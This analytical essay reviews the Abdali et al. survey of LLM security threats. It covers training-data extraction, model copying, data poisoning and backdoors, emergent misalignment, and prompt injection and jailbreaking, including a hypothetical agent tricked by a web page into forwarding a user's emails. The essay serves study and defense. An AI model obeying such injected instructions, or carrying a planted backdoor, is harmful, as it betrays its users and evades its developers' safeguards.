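# The Abdali et al. survey of security threats to large language models

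## What the survey is and how it divides the field

*Securing Large Language Models* surveys research on how large language models (LLMs) leak data, come under attack and cause harm, and on what developers and users can do about it. An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Sara Abdali, Richard Anarfi, CJ Barberan and Jia He, all of Microsoft, posted the first version as a preprint in March 2024. The second version, dated 11 June 2025, adds a fifth author, Erfan Shayegani of the University of California, Riverside. Both versions include a note that the work is independent research and does not necessarily represent the views of any organization.

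### How a language model gets its behavior

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing e^(score of k), for each token k, by the sum of e^(score) over the whole vocabulary. The software running the model samples one token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

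A token's score depends on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that developers set in stages. An LLM has anywhere from millions to trillions of them. During pre-training, the network predicts the next token in text collected mostly from the web. After each batch of predictions, an optimization procedure adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token would have scored slightly higher. Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the next token. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Developers often then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from fine-tuning and RLHF.

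After training, the parameters usually stay fixed, and people steer the model through the prompt, the text it receives as input. A company that builds a product on an LLM typically puts its own instructions before the user's message. It may also turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a mail account, so that other software carries out some of the model's output as commands.

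Attackers can target a model both during training and in use. Anyone whose web pages end up in the training data has a small influence on the parameters. When the model is in use, the company's instructions, the user's question and any document the model processes all arrive in the same sequence of tokens, which makes it hard for the model to distinguish the company's instructions from instructions contained in a document.

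### Five themes and three classes of attack

Abdali and colleagues group the research under five themes. Under the second theme, they sort attacks into three classes, each with its own row here.

| Theme | Contents |
|---|---|
| Security and privacy | Leaks of sensitive information; memorized training data; security holes in generated code |
| Adversarial attacks: model-based | Extraction and imitation, which copy a model or its behavior |
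| Adversarial attacks: training-time | Data poisoning, which corrupts training data; backdoors, which plant a hidden trigger |
| Adversarial attacks: inference-time | Paraphrasing, spoofing, prompt injection and jailbreaking, all while a trained model is in use |
| Misuse | Factual errors; toxic and discriminatory text; copyright infringement and plagiarism; misinformation |
| Mitigation | Editing models; red teaming and its variants; detecting generated text |
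| Future research | 26 proposals |

A glossary near the front defines 18 terms, from "unlearning" to "watermarking", and points to the part of the survey that covers each one. The authors intend it for quick reference and warn that it is no substitute for a full explanation. The warning is fair. The entries on prompt leaking and jailbreaking, for example, describe the method in nearly the same words (deceptive prompts that alter a model's output), and both mention the exposure of confidential information. The difference is in the goal, since attackers use prompt leaking to get the hidden text of the original prompt and jailbreaking to get output that the developer wanted to block.

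Abdali and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on other researchers' results. They summarize each paper's method and main finding in a few sentences, sometimes list several papers in a table, and add comments. In their introduction they call for rigorous and systematic analysis, but they give no search terms, list of databases or rule for choosing papers, and much of the bibliography consists of preprints. The survey is therefore a decent guide to the kinds of attack that researchers had demonstrated by early 2024, but not to how common or serious each kind is. Ten papers under a heading may reflect a serious problem or just a fashionable one, and a topic may be missing only because Abdali and colleagues overlooked it.

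De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues (2025) select papers more strictly in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. They print their search queries, name their databases and, with a few exceptions for relevance or citation impact, include only peer-reviewed work from 2021 to 2025, for a total of 66 papers. They treat a vulnerability in depth only if at least three of four earlier surveys left it out. (The Abdali survey is not one of the four.) Requiring peer review can miss new attacks, which tend to appear first as preprints, but readers can at least see what the survey excludes and why.

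### Testing the division

Abdali and colleagues present their three classes of attack as following the life cycle of a model, but only the "training-time" and "inference-time" classes are named for stages in that cycle. The term "model-based" describes the target of an attack or, by the survey's definition, the weaknesses that allow it, which stem from the inherent design and architecture of LLMs.

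Model extraction, the main entry in the survey's class of architectural flaws, also fits its definition of an inference-time vulnerability. An attacker sends a finished model many queries and uses the answers to build an approximate copy. The survey defines an inference-time vulnerability as one that shows itself during the model's interaction with users or other systems, which includes sending queries. Extraction is harder to see as an architectural flaw, because a differently built model that answered equally well would be about as easy to copy. It differs from other attacks in what the attacker obtains. That is a good reason to give it a heading, but it is not the reason that separates poisoning from prompt injection.

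Other entries also fit awkwardly into the survey's categories. An attacker plants a backdoor during training and triggers it during use, and the survey classifies it by when it was planted. In a spoofing attack, someone runs an altered model that imitates a well-known one. The survey counts this as an inference-time attack, although the attacker need not touch the original model at any stage. ProPILE, a tool for testing how much personal information a model will reveal, appears in both the chapter on leaks and a table of prompt injection attacks.

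These problems with the classes do not make the descriptions of the attacks wrong, but anyone using the classes as a checklist would do better to sort attacks separately by what the attacker wants and when the attacker acts. Extraction would then be an attempt to copy a model during use, and poisoning an attempt to change a model during training, so each would have a distinct place.

The misuse chapter has an even looser boundary. It covers students who hand in generated essays, which is misuse even though the model is working as intended. It also covers factual errors, where a model confidently gives a false answer to an honest question and no attacker is involved. Toxic language can occur with or without an ill-intentioned user. The survey describes work by Deshpande and colleagues in which ChatGPT became considerably more toxic after the researchers gave it a persona, and more so when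 they explicitly told it to say negative things. The survey also traces toxic output to training data and design choices. The clearest misuse in the survey, getting a chatbot to write ransomware or build phishing sites, appears in the chapter on security and privacy, under generated code.

It makes some sense for the survey to cover accidents as well as attacks, because anyone who runs a chatbot has to deal with both, and some remedies work for both. Detecting generated text helps against plagiarism and misinformation, and editing a model's stored facts can in principle correct a false one whether it came from an accident or an attack.

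The survey divides the field without a threat model, meaning an explicit statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what access they have. This makes it difficult to judge a defense, since a filter that catches honest mistakes may not stop a person who studies the filter and works around it. The mitigation chapter is also lopsided for a reader worried about attackers. It devotes eight subsections to detecting generated text, while defenses against prompt injection get a few sentences in the earlier chapter on attacks.

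### One attack, filed five ways

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find a hotel. One of the web pages it opens contains an instruction, in text too faint for a person to notice, to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger, and the agent follows it.

Abdali and colleagues would class this attack as an inference-time vulnerability, specifically an "indirect" prompt injection, because the attacker plants the text in a source the model will read and never addresses the model directly. The second version of their survey adds that each tool an agent has gives attackers another place to put such instructions. The stolen emails are harder to classify, because the survey's definition of data leakage covers private information that appears in the model's own completion, and here the information leaves through a mail program.

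The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy that separates the attacker's goals from the stage at which the attack occurs. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks along five axes: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. Its index groups attacks mainly by what they violate. Indirect prompt injection appears three times, under availability, integrity and privacy. The hotel case is a privacy compromise. If the page had told the agent to praise one hotel, the same technique would have been an integrity violation.

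The index of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also classes model extraction as a privacy compromise, but only in its list for predictive AI, the kind of system that classifies or forecasts. The list for generative AI includes extracting prompts and data but not the model itself. This looks like a gap, given the attacks on LLMs that the Abdali survey describes. That reading is tentative, because the publication page has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on page x, where the index begins. NIST plans to correct it in a future update. The NIST taxonomy also excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, so it would not cover the first part of the Abdali survey's misuse chapter.

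Security practitioners more often start from the top-ten list of LLM risks by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which the survey also cites. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026, drawing on thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The other entries are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. By including misinformation, OWASP treats false output as a security matter, as the survey does.

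The OWASP entries overlap, which does no harm in a list of things to fix. The hotel case involves the top three. Prompt injection got the instruction in, excessive agency let the agent act on it, and the result was a disclosure of sensitive information. In the OWASP (2026) announcement of 1 September, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes excessive agency as the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly, and advises companies to limit in advance what a deceived agent can reach. His advice is about permissions, which none of the survey's three classes covers.

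*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security vendor Invicti, points to a complication for any scheme that classifies attacks by when they happen. If an agent saves injected text to its long-term memory, or the text gets into a document collection the agent consults, it affects every later session that reads from that store. The effect persists much as it would after poisoning, even though nobody has retrained the model.

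Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, use four categories: prompt injection and jailbreaking, adversarial attacks, misuse by malicious actors, and risks intrinsic to autonomous agents. The hotel case belongs in the first, since they mention web pages among the places where indirect injections can be hidden. The second includes both poisoned training data and tampered inputs, which the Abdali survey would separate by when the attack happens. The third requires a malicious actor, so it excludes honest factual errors. The fourth covers agents that deceive their users or pursue goals of their own. It would include an agent that forwarded the emails without any planted instruction, a problem that needs a very different fix from the hotel case and has no class in the Abdali survey.

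De Maio and colleagues divide the field entirely by phase, into training, inference and deployment. Prompts belong to inference, while plug-ins and programming interfaces belong to deployment. By those definitions, the hidden instruction is an inference problem, and the mail tool that made it harmful is a deployment problem. The most obvious gap in the Abdali scheme is the lack of a deployment phase, which would cover permissions. Deployment is also thinly researched, with 10 papers in De Maio and colleagues' count, against 39 on inference and 18 on training.

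### What the second version changed

The June 2025 revision keeps the same themes and classes. It adds a paragraph on agents to the discussion of prompt injection. It also covers emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a small set of poisoned code makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. It discusses the same study of this effect under both generated code and data poisoning. The discussion of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, now includes blue, purple and "rainbow" teaming. A new appendix contains a proof of a limit on how well any detector can tell machine-written text from human text.

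Both versions of the survey list the same 26 research proposals, apart from light rewording, although the body of the later version covers fifteen more months of research. The proposals fall into three groups. Nine concern security and privacy (three on leakage and memorization, six on generated code), seven concern vulnerabilities, and ten concern mitigation (five on detecting generated text, two on editing models, three on red and green teaming). Misuse has no group of its own. One proposal mentions conversational agents, but none addresses the concerns about tools in the new paragraph on agents. None of the seven proposals on vulnerabilities mentions model extraction or imitation, although Abdali and colleagues end their discussion of those attacks by saying there is much room for further investigation.

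## Leaked data, memorized text and insecure code

If a person's name, email address or phone number is on the web, it may be in an LLM's training data, even if that person has never used an LLM. Abdali and colleagues therefore begin with personal information, and use three terms for the risks. Memorization means that a model retains and reproduces text from its training data. Association is its ability to connect pieces of information, such as a name and an address. Data leakage is any exposure of private information in the model's output.

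Suppose Ines Vogel's message to a mailing list, with her email address at the bottom, ended up in a model's training data. If someone pastes in the lines just before the address and the model continues with the address, this is called memorization. It is association if someone who has never seen the message asks for Ines Vogel's email address and gets it. A third person asks about her health, and the model infers from her remarks about insulin prices that she probably has diabetes, although she never said so. All three are leaks, but a model that recites the opening of a Dickens novel has memorized text without leaking anything.

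Deleting the address from the training data would stop the model from reciting it, but would not stop the model from inferring the diabetes. The survey covers inferred facts only briefly. It recommends giving the model "proper instructions" but cites no study of how well they work.

### Two measures of memorization

Abdali and colleagues take their formula for memorization from Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. It treats the training text as a set C of contexts. Each context is a pair (s, y), where s is a stretch of text and y is the token that actually came next. A context counts as memorized if the model f gives y the highest score of any token in its vocabulary. The memorized share is then

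M(f) = (number of pairs in C for which argmax f(s) = y) / |C|

If a note in the training data reads "Call me as soon as possible on 0142", and each word and digit is one token, there are ten tokens to predict after the first word, six words and four digits. A model that gets every word right and every digit wrong scores 6/10, or 60%. A model that gets all four digits but only two of the words right also scores 60%, although only this second model reveals the number. The word "possible" counts as memorized if the model predicts it correctly, even though most English speakers can finish "as soon as", and so can a model that has never seen the note.

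Tirumala and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "can also be seen as accuracy". The survey omits this remark and introduces the formula just after explaining that most researchers use "memorization" to mean learning text verbatim. The measure suited its original purpose of tracking models of different sizes through training, since it takes little computation. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer passes over the text to reach 90%. But the measure is a poor guide to privacy, where long unbroken runs of correct tokens matter. If a model got each token right 90% of the time, independently, it would get 50 in a row with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Real errors come in clusters, so the true figure would differ by an amount that can't be calculated from the score alone.

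Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, searched the output of nine open models for memorized text. They prompted the models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each and checked the training data for verbatim matches of at least 50 tokens. Apart from quotations, news articles written after the training sets shared no run longer than 25 tokens with them, so the researchers doubled that length to be safe. Matches made up between 0.1% and 1% of the generated tokens, although one model reached 1.4%.

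The memorization rate is a share of the model's output, not of its training data, which is easy to miss in the survey's phrase "the fraction of memorization". Nasr and colleagues call the rate hard to interpret, since a model that repeated one memorized passage thousands of times would have a high rate but reveal almost nothing. They therefore also counted distinct memorized 50-token strings and found between about 365,000 and 2.9 million per model. The survey reports that LLaMA and Mistral memorized millions of strings and OPT, an older family of models from Meta, hundreds of thousands. Those figures match the extrapolations by Nasr and colleagues. The ranking is the same for strings the researchers actually found, of which the smaller LLaMA model produced 627,719 and the smallest OPT model 38,941.

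How much memorized text an attacker can extract also depends on what the attacker already has. For GPT-Neo 6B, Nasr and colleagues compared random prompts with the true beginnings of 16,647 training sequences. Given the true beginnings, the model completed 5,010 of the sequences. Over several hundred billion generated tokens, the random prompts recovered 1,799 of those 5,010, plus 618 that the true beginnings had missed.

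### Email addresses and phone numbers

The survey takes its distinction between memorization and association from *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* by Huang, Shao and Chang (2022). They studied three GPT-Neo models, whose training data includes a large archive of Enron emails. They excluded Enron's own addresses, because their first.last@enron.com pattern is easy to guess, which left 3,238 pairs of names and non-Enron addresses.

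To test memorization, Huang and colleagues gave each model the text that came just before an address. Given 200 tokens, the largest model (2.7 billion parameters) produced 285 addresses correctly, or 8.8%, and the smallest produced 36. To test association, they gave only the name. With the prompt "the email address of [name] is", the largest model got one address right out of 3,238. A prompt that imitated the header of a forwarded email did better, at 1.24%, but they suspect that the familiar wording led the model to recall particular messages. The same prompt also got 0.19% right on addresses that were not in the training data, so some of the correct answers were guesses.

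When the attacker also knew the domain (the part after the @), accuracy rose to 37% with five examples in the prompt. A simple rule for guessing addresses from names did better, at 47%. The survey correctly reports that association was weak and that risk grew with model size, but it omits the guessing rule, which is the best evidence for Huang and colleagues' conclusion that these models were "relatively safe". That conclusion applies to small models from around 2021, and they warn that it may not hold for larger ones.

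ProPILE, the probing tool that the survey files under two headings, gives the model more to go on. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *ProPILE*, designed one method for the people whose data is at stake and another for the companies that train models. In the black-box method, a person fills a prompt with everything about themselves except one item, say the phone number, and checks whether the model supplies it. If the service reveals token probabilities, they can also multiply the probabilities of the number's tokens to get the chance of the model producing it. (Kim and colleagues still call this black-box access. The survey's chapter on detecting generated text would call it white-box.)

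One study tested whether OPT-1.3B leaks personal data, using the names, phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses of 10,000 people. On average, the model gave the right person's details a higher probability than a random person's. Adding a person's phone number to their name in the prompt made the model about five times as likely to produce their exact email address.

The white-box method is for a company that can look inside its model. Kim and colleagues trained 20 vectors of numbers to go in front of the ordinary prompt. They used the records of 128 other people to adjust the vectors until the model was as likely as possible to give the right phone number. Exact matches rose from 0.0047% with five handwritten prompts to 1.3% with the trained vectors. Abdali and colleagues describe both methods but not these results. The results suggest that a person who tests a chatbot on their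 own data and finds nothing has not learned much about the worst case.

Even tiny leak rates can add up. If a prompt has a 0.01% chance of producing someone's number, and 10,000 users each try it ten times, the model should produce the number about ten times.

### Keeping private text private

To address leakage and memorization, Abdali and colleagues propose combining several layers of defense, from the choice of training data to monitoring users for suspicious behavior. They also call for new ways to reduce memorization, such as model editing, and for research into which kinds of data models memorize most, a question they describe as underexplored. Tirumala and colleagues had already begun to study this question. They found that models memorize nouns and numbers sooner than verbs and adjectives, which is a privacy concern because names and phone numbers consist mostly of nouns and numbers.

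The survey's second version adds several remedies, including removing duplicates from the training data. Huang and colleagues also recommend deduplication, citing earlier work in which it substantially reduced memorization. Nasr and colleagues, however, tested two sizes of a model called Pythia, each in an ordinary version and one trained on deduplicated text. The deduplicated versions produced slightly more memorized text, 0.58% against 0.45% at the smaller size and 0.60% against 0.55% at the larger. Two comparisons don't refute the remedy, but they are a reason not to rely on it alone. Unlearning, which removes risky data and retrains the model, put previously safe data at risk in work by Jaydeep Borkar that the survey cites.

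The survey names differential privacy as one possible layer of defense. During training, the developer limits how far any one example can move the parameters and adds random noise to each adjustment. The aim is to guarantee that, for any two training sets that differ in a single example, the probability of any given outcome under one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, sometimes plus a small allowance. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and, usually, a less accurate model.

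Differential privacy's guarantee depends on what counts as one example. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, describes a study by Lukas and colleagues in which sentence-level differential privacy reduced leakage, but about 3% of the sequences containing personal information still leaked. Repetition is one possible reason. If a phone number appears in k sentences, the maximum factor by which it can change the probability of an outcome grows from e^ε to e^(kε). With ε = 1, that limit is about 2.7 for one appearance and about 22,000 for ten, which is too loose to give meaningful protection.

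Many commercial chatbots rely on training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Nasr and colleagues found that these measures can hide memorized text without removing it from the model. Under ordinary prompting, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output matched their collection of web text. They then found a prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot, and for $200 they extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages, some with personal details.

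*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much text can get past such safeguards. Cooper and colleagues had already extracted entire books from Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download. The new study tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. It measured the share of a book's words that a model reproduced in order, counting only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter book, the best runs extracted 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Extracting the text from Gemini and Grok required no jailbreak.

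These results are not typical. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that Llama was known to have memorized heavily. They also used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the four. GPT-4.1's low figure, for example, comes from a run that ended when the model refused to continue after the first chapter, so it is weak evidence of how much of the book the model had memorized. A famous novel quoted all over the web is also much easier to extract than an email address that appears once. The study is strong evidence on copyright, but for privacy it mostly shows that a refusal does not prove the model no longer contains the text.

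### Does an assistant make code less secure?

The survey also covers generated code that works but has security holes. GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, ran on a model trained on public code, including its mistakes. The survey reports that Pearce and colleagues tested the security of Copilot's programs and suggested that it reproduces the bugs most visible in open-source code. Khoury and colleagues found that ChatGPT frequently wrote insecure programs, even though it refused to write attack code. It could sometimes explain persuasively why its code was vulnerable, but only when asked.

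Sandoval and colleagues instead studied people writing low-level C code, the kind that handles memory directly. Participants who had an AI assistant's suggestions did not produce severe security bugs at a higher rate than those without them. Abdali and colleagues call this "somewhat surprising" given the earlier work.

The conflict between the studies is less surprising given what each one compared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 programs from an assistant have a serious hole. A study that examines only those programs will correctly report that the assistant often writes insecure code. If programmers working alone also leave a serious hole in 30 of every 100 programs, a study with a control group will correctly report that the assistant makes no difference. The survey's account of Sandoval and colleagues suggests that people did not simply catch the assistant's mistakes,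 since participants edited its suggestions and could still leave the bugs in.

The choice of tasks may also affect a study's results. Researchers who test an assistant's security often write scenarios designed to expose weaknesses, so their tests should reveal more weaknesses than everyday work would. Khoury and colleagues also found that the same request could yield secure code in one programming language and insecure code in another, so a result for C may not hold for, say, a web application. A study that counts only severe bugs can also miss a rise in minor ones.

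The survey lists six obstacles to measuring the security of generated code, drawing on experiments by Siddiq and colleagues. It also makes six proposals on code, which address these obstacles almost one for one.

| Obstacle | Proposal |
|---|---|
| The same prompt can give different code each time | Record the prompt, model version and random seed |
| Usage limits keep samples small | Generate larger and more varied collections of code |
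| Invented test scenarios are simpler than real software | Design realistic tests, including deliberate attacks |
| Small changes to a prompt change the code | Make models write secure code whatever the prompt |
| Flaws of the programming language look like flaws of the model | Compare languages |
| Secure practice changes over time | Keep training data and tests up to date |

Some of these proposals are hard to carry out. Recording the version and the seed helps little once a company changes or withdraws the model, so Ahmed and colleagues ran their experiments on books within about a month. For larger collections of code, the survey suggests having a model evaluate its own programs, but Khoury and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes flagged secure programs as vulnerable.

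The survey's second version, in its discussion of red teaming, mentions Purple Llama CyberSecEval (2023), a shared benchmark that tests whether coding assistants suggest insecure code and whether they help with cyberattacks. The benchmark makes it easier to compare assistants, but it can't settle the disagreement between Pearce and Sandoval unless human programmers take the same test, and none of the six proposals includes this.

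## Attacks on the model, its training and its use

The survey's chapter on adversarial attacks mostly covers deliberate attempts to copy a model, corrupt what it learns or misdirect it in use. Personal data leaks and security vulnerabilities in generated code can also occur without anyone intending them.

### Copying a model

Extraction, the copying of a model from its answers, is hard to distinguish from imitation. Abdali and colleagues describe an imitator as also collecting a model's answers, then using them to fine-tune their own model. Other researchers do not keep the two terms separate either. *Are You Copying My Model?* (Peng, Yi and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 paper by Orekondy and colleagues as work on extraction, while *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) cites the same paper as work on imitation.

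The purpose of the copy better distinguishes extraction from imitation. Extraction aims to produce a stand-in for one particular model. In "model leeching", the survey's clearest example, the attacker can practice attacks on the stand-in without limits, then use the successful ones against the original. Imitation aims to improve the imitator's own model, which doesn't have to share the original's quirks. Both are forms of distillation, which means training one model on another's output and is an attack only if the owner hasn't allowed it. The survey's glossary also lists "prompt extraction" as a form of model extraction, but stealing a hidden prompt does little to help an attacker copy the model.

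Gudibande and colleagues tested how well open models could imitate ChatGPT. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had already posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' outputs with ChatGPT's and rated roughly 70% of them as equal or better. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the fine-tuned models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. They had learned to sound like ChatGPT, but one answered a technical question in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, and got the content completely wrong.

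The survey reports this weakness correctly but omits the experiment in which imitation worked. When Gudibande and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 ChatGPT-generated questions and answers in the style of a single factual benchmark, accuracy on that benchmark improved greatly and soon approached ChatGPT's. Copying one skill seems much easier than copying a whole chatbot. They also found that a stronger starting model helped more than additional imitation data, so their pessimism applies best to people with small models. A rival company that already has a strong model and wants to fill one gap is in a much better position. Because the broad dataset came from public web pages, a company that only watches for suspicious queries could miss this kind of copying.

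### A defense listed as an attack

Abdali and colleagues wrongly describe EmbMarker, the survey's first example of an extraction method. In both versions, they write that it "allows for model extraction while preserving the model's functionality". Peng and colleagues designed EmbMarker to help a company prove that someone has copied its model.

It protects services that sell embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The company secretly chooses 20 fairly common words and one target embedding, e_t. When a customer submits a text with the true embedding e_o, the company returns

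(1 − q) · e_o + q · e_t, rescaled to length 1

where q is the number of different secret words in the text divided by four, up to a maximum of 1. A text with one secret word therefore gets a mixture of three parts true embedding to one part target, and a text with none gets the true embedding. A thief who trains a model on these answers also trains it to drift toward the target. To check a suspicious service, the company submits some texts made of secret words and others without any, and tests whether the first group lands closer to the target.

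In experiments on four datasets, the test identified copied models with p-values below 0.00001, against a threshold of 0.005. Altering the embeddings changed the accuracy of classifiers built on them by at most about 0.2 percentage points. However, *WARDEN* (2024) presents an attack that removes EmbMarker's watermark, along with a stronger watermark to replace it.

Another of the survey's examples of extraction, a method it calls Mondarin, is described as making a cheaper service by shortening customers' prompts before sending them to the original model. This does not seem to be extraction either, because the reseller still depends on that model for every answer and never obtains a copy.

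### Poisoning and backdoors

The survey puts data poisoning and backdoors under separate headings, but poisoning is a method of attack that can result in a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase.

Poisoning is a common way to plant a backdoor, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) treats backdoor poisoning as a subclass of data poisoning. But an attacker with access to a model's parameters may be able to plant a backdoor by changing them directly. Poisoning can also do harm without a trigger. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), a small model learned to refuse ordinary instructions after training on data that was 5% poisoned. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study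 in which training on 100 to 500 politically slanted answers gave a model a bias that extended beyond those examples.

The survey's two main examples of poisoning, by Wallace and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues, both use trigger phrases, so they fit its definition of a backdoor. Its table of poisoning attacks and mitigations also includes a method by Prabhumoye and colleagues for making models less toxic by adding toxicity scores or written descriptions to the training data. The method involves no attacker, and Abdali and colleagues mention no test of it on poisoned data. It would fit better in their discussion of toxic language.

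The survey's examples of backdoors include two that address weaknesses in earlier attacks. Strange words in a prompt can give an attack away, so ProAttack uses the wording of the prompt itself as the trigger and leaves the labels on the poisoned examples correct. Retraining a model for another task can weaken a backdoor, so NOTABLE puts the backdoor in the encoder, the part of the model that turns text into internal representations, where it works across different tasks.

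### Are larger models easier to poison?

Abdali and colleagues report that about 100 poisoned examples can distort a model's output and that larger models are more susceptible. They cite *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), whose abstract makes much the same claim but whose experimental results are more mixed.

In one experiment, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models on roughly 5,000 examples, including 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled positive. A model with 3 billion parameters then misjudged 92.8% of negative texts about Bond across 13 tasks it had not been trained on. When the poisoned examples had correct labels, which a human checker would accept, the error rate was still 55.6%. Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, and the 3-billion-parameter model had more than twice the error rate of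 one with 770 million.

A second experiment tested an attack meant to ruin the output on any task whenever the trigger appeared. The smallest model lost 36.9 points on average, and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, lost 25.0. The survey leaves out this result, in which the effect of model size was reversed.

Souly and colleagues studied how much poisoned data an attacker needs when the model and its training data grow together, as they usually do in practice. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents teaching the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

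For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for this model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Souly and colleagues suggest one possible reason that the number stays constant, which is that larger models learn more from each example, and this offsets the extra clean text.

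The researchers also found this pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests in the presence of a trigger, the number of poisoned examples required changed little as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A larger dataset therefore offers less protection than the percentage of poisoned data suggests, and collecting more of the web also gives attackers more places to plant text.

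This is not yet a practical attack on a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and more complicated ones may take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the fine-tuning and safety training that follow pre-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. However, Li and Fung describe work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through safety training, although those researchers did not plant them during pre-training.

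The defenses that Wan and colleagues tried helped but had drawbacks. Stopping training early cut the error rate on James Bond from 92.8% to 21.4%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%. Discarding the 6.3% of examples that the model fitted worst removed half of the poisoned ones and cut the error rate to 35.2%. Developers usually don't know whether anyone has poisoned their data, so they have to decide how much accuracy to give up as a precaution.

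### Emergent misalignment

The emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found after fine-tuning models on insecure code is harder to classify. Abdali and colleagues mention models endorsing harmful ideas and expressing support for Hitler.

Emergent misalignment needs no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. Whether it is poisoning depends on how the code got into the training data. The survey calls the data "poisoned" but defines emergent misalignment as "unintended" behavior. Its glossary allows for accidental poisoning by careless data providers, so under that definition a company could accidentally poison its own model.

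Ordinary checks may well miss the problem. Someone who searched the training data for hateful text would find only code, and a test of the model's programming would not include questions about Hitler. Tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests could also falsely reassure testers, because the affected models still refused many of them. The problem should be easier to find than a backdoor, because a tester could find it by asking about enough different subjects, without guessing a secret phrase.

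### Whose instructions the attacker overrides

Most of the inference-time attacks in the survey involve prompts, but the class also includes paraphrasing and spoofing, which mainly concern detecting and imitating generated text. The glossary barely separates prompt leaking from jailbreaking. Prompt attacks are easier to tell apart by who writes the malicious text and whose instructions or rules it overrides.

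| Attack | Who writes the text | What it overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | Instructions from the company that built the product |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider, in a web page, email or document | The user's request, and often the company's instructions |
| Prompt leaking | Usually the user | The company's wish to keep its prompt secret |
| Jailbreaking | Usually the user | The developer's safety training or filters |

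The difference affects the choice of defense. A developer can train a model to refuse to explain how to make a weapon, whoever asks. The same training can't prevent the hotel attack described earlier, in which a web page told an agent to send emails to a stranger, because forwarding an email is acceptable when the user wants it. The agent would have to recognize that the request came from the web page and not from its user.

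The attacks can also occur together. Li and Fung describe jailbreaking as closely related to prompt injection and often overlapping with it. A web page that got an agent to write malware would be both an indirect injection and a jailbreak.

Several of the survey's examples of prompt injection would not count as injection under this scheme. Kang and colleagues got models to write hate speech and conspiracy theories despite content filters, which is jailbreaking. The method advICL inserts, deletes and swaps characters in the examples within a prompt. It causes mistakes without giving the model new instructions, so it is neither injection nor jailbreaking. The privacy test ProPILE is also neither. Abdali and colleagues also write that prompt leaking can reveal "confidential training prompts", but a hidden prompt is not training data, and leaking it does not by itself expose any.

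### Success rates and defenses

Abdali and colleagues report that, in a 2023 study of thousands of real prompts by Shen and colleagues, some jailbreaks had attack success rates as high as 0.99 on ChatGPT and GPT-4. This rate is for the most effective prompts, and a typical one may have done much worse. It also applies to 2023 models, which their developers have since replaced. The survey's second version repeats the figure two years later without adding a newer one.

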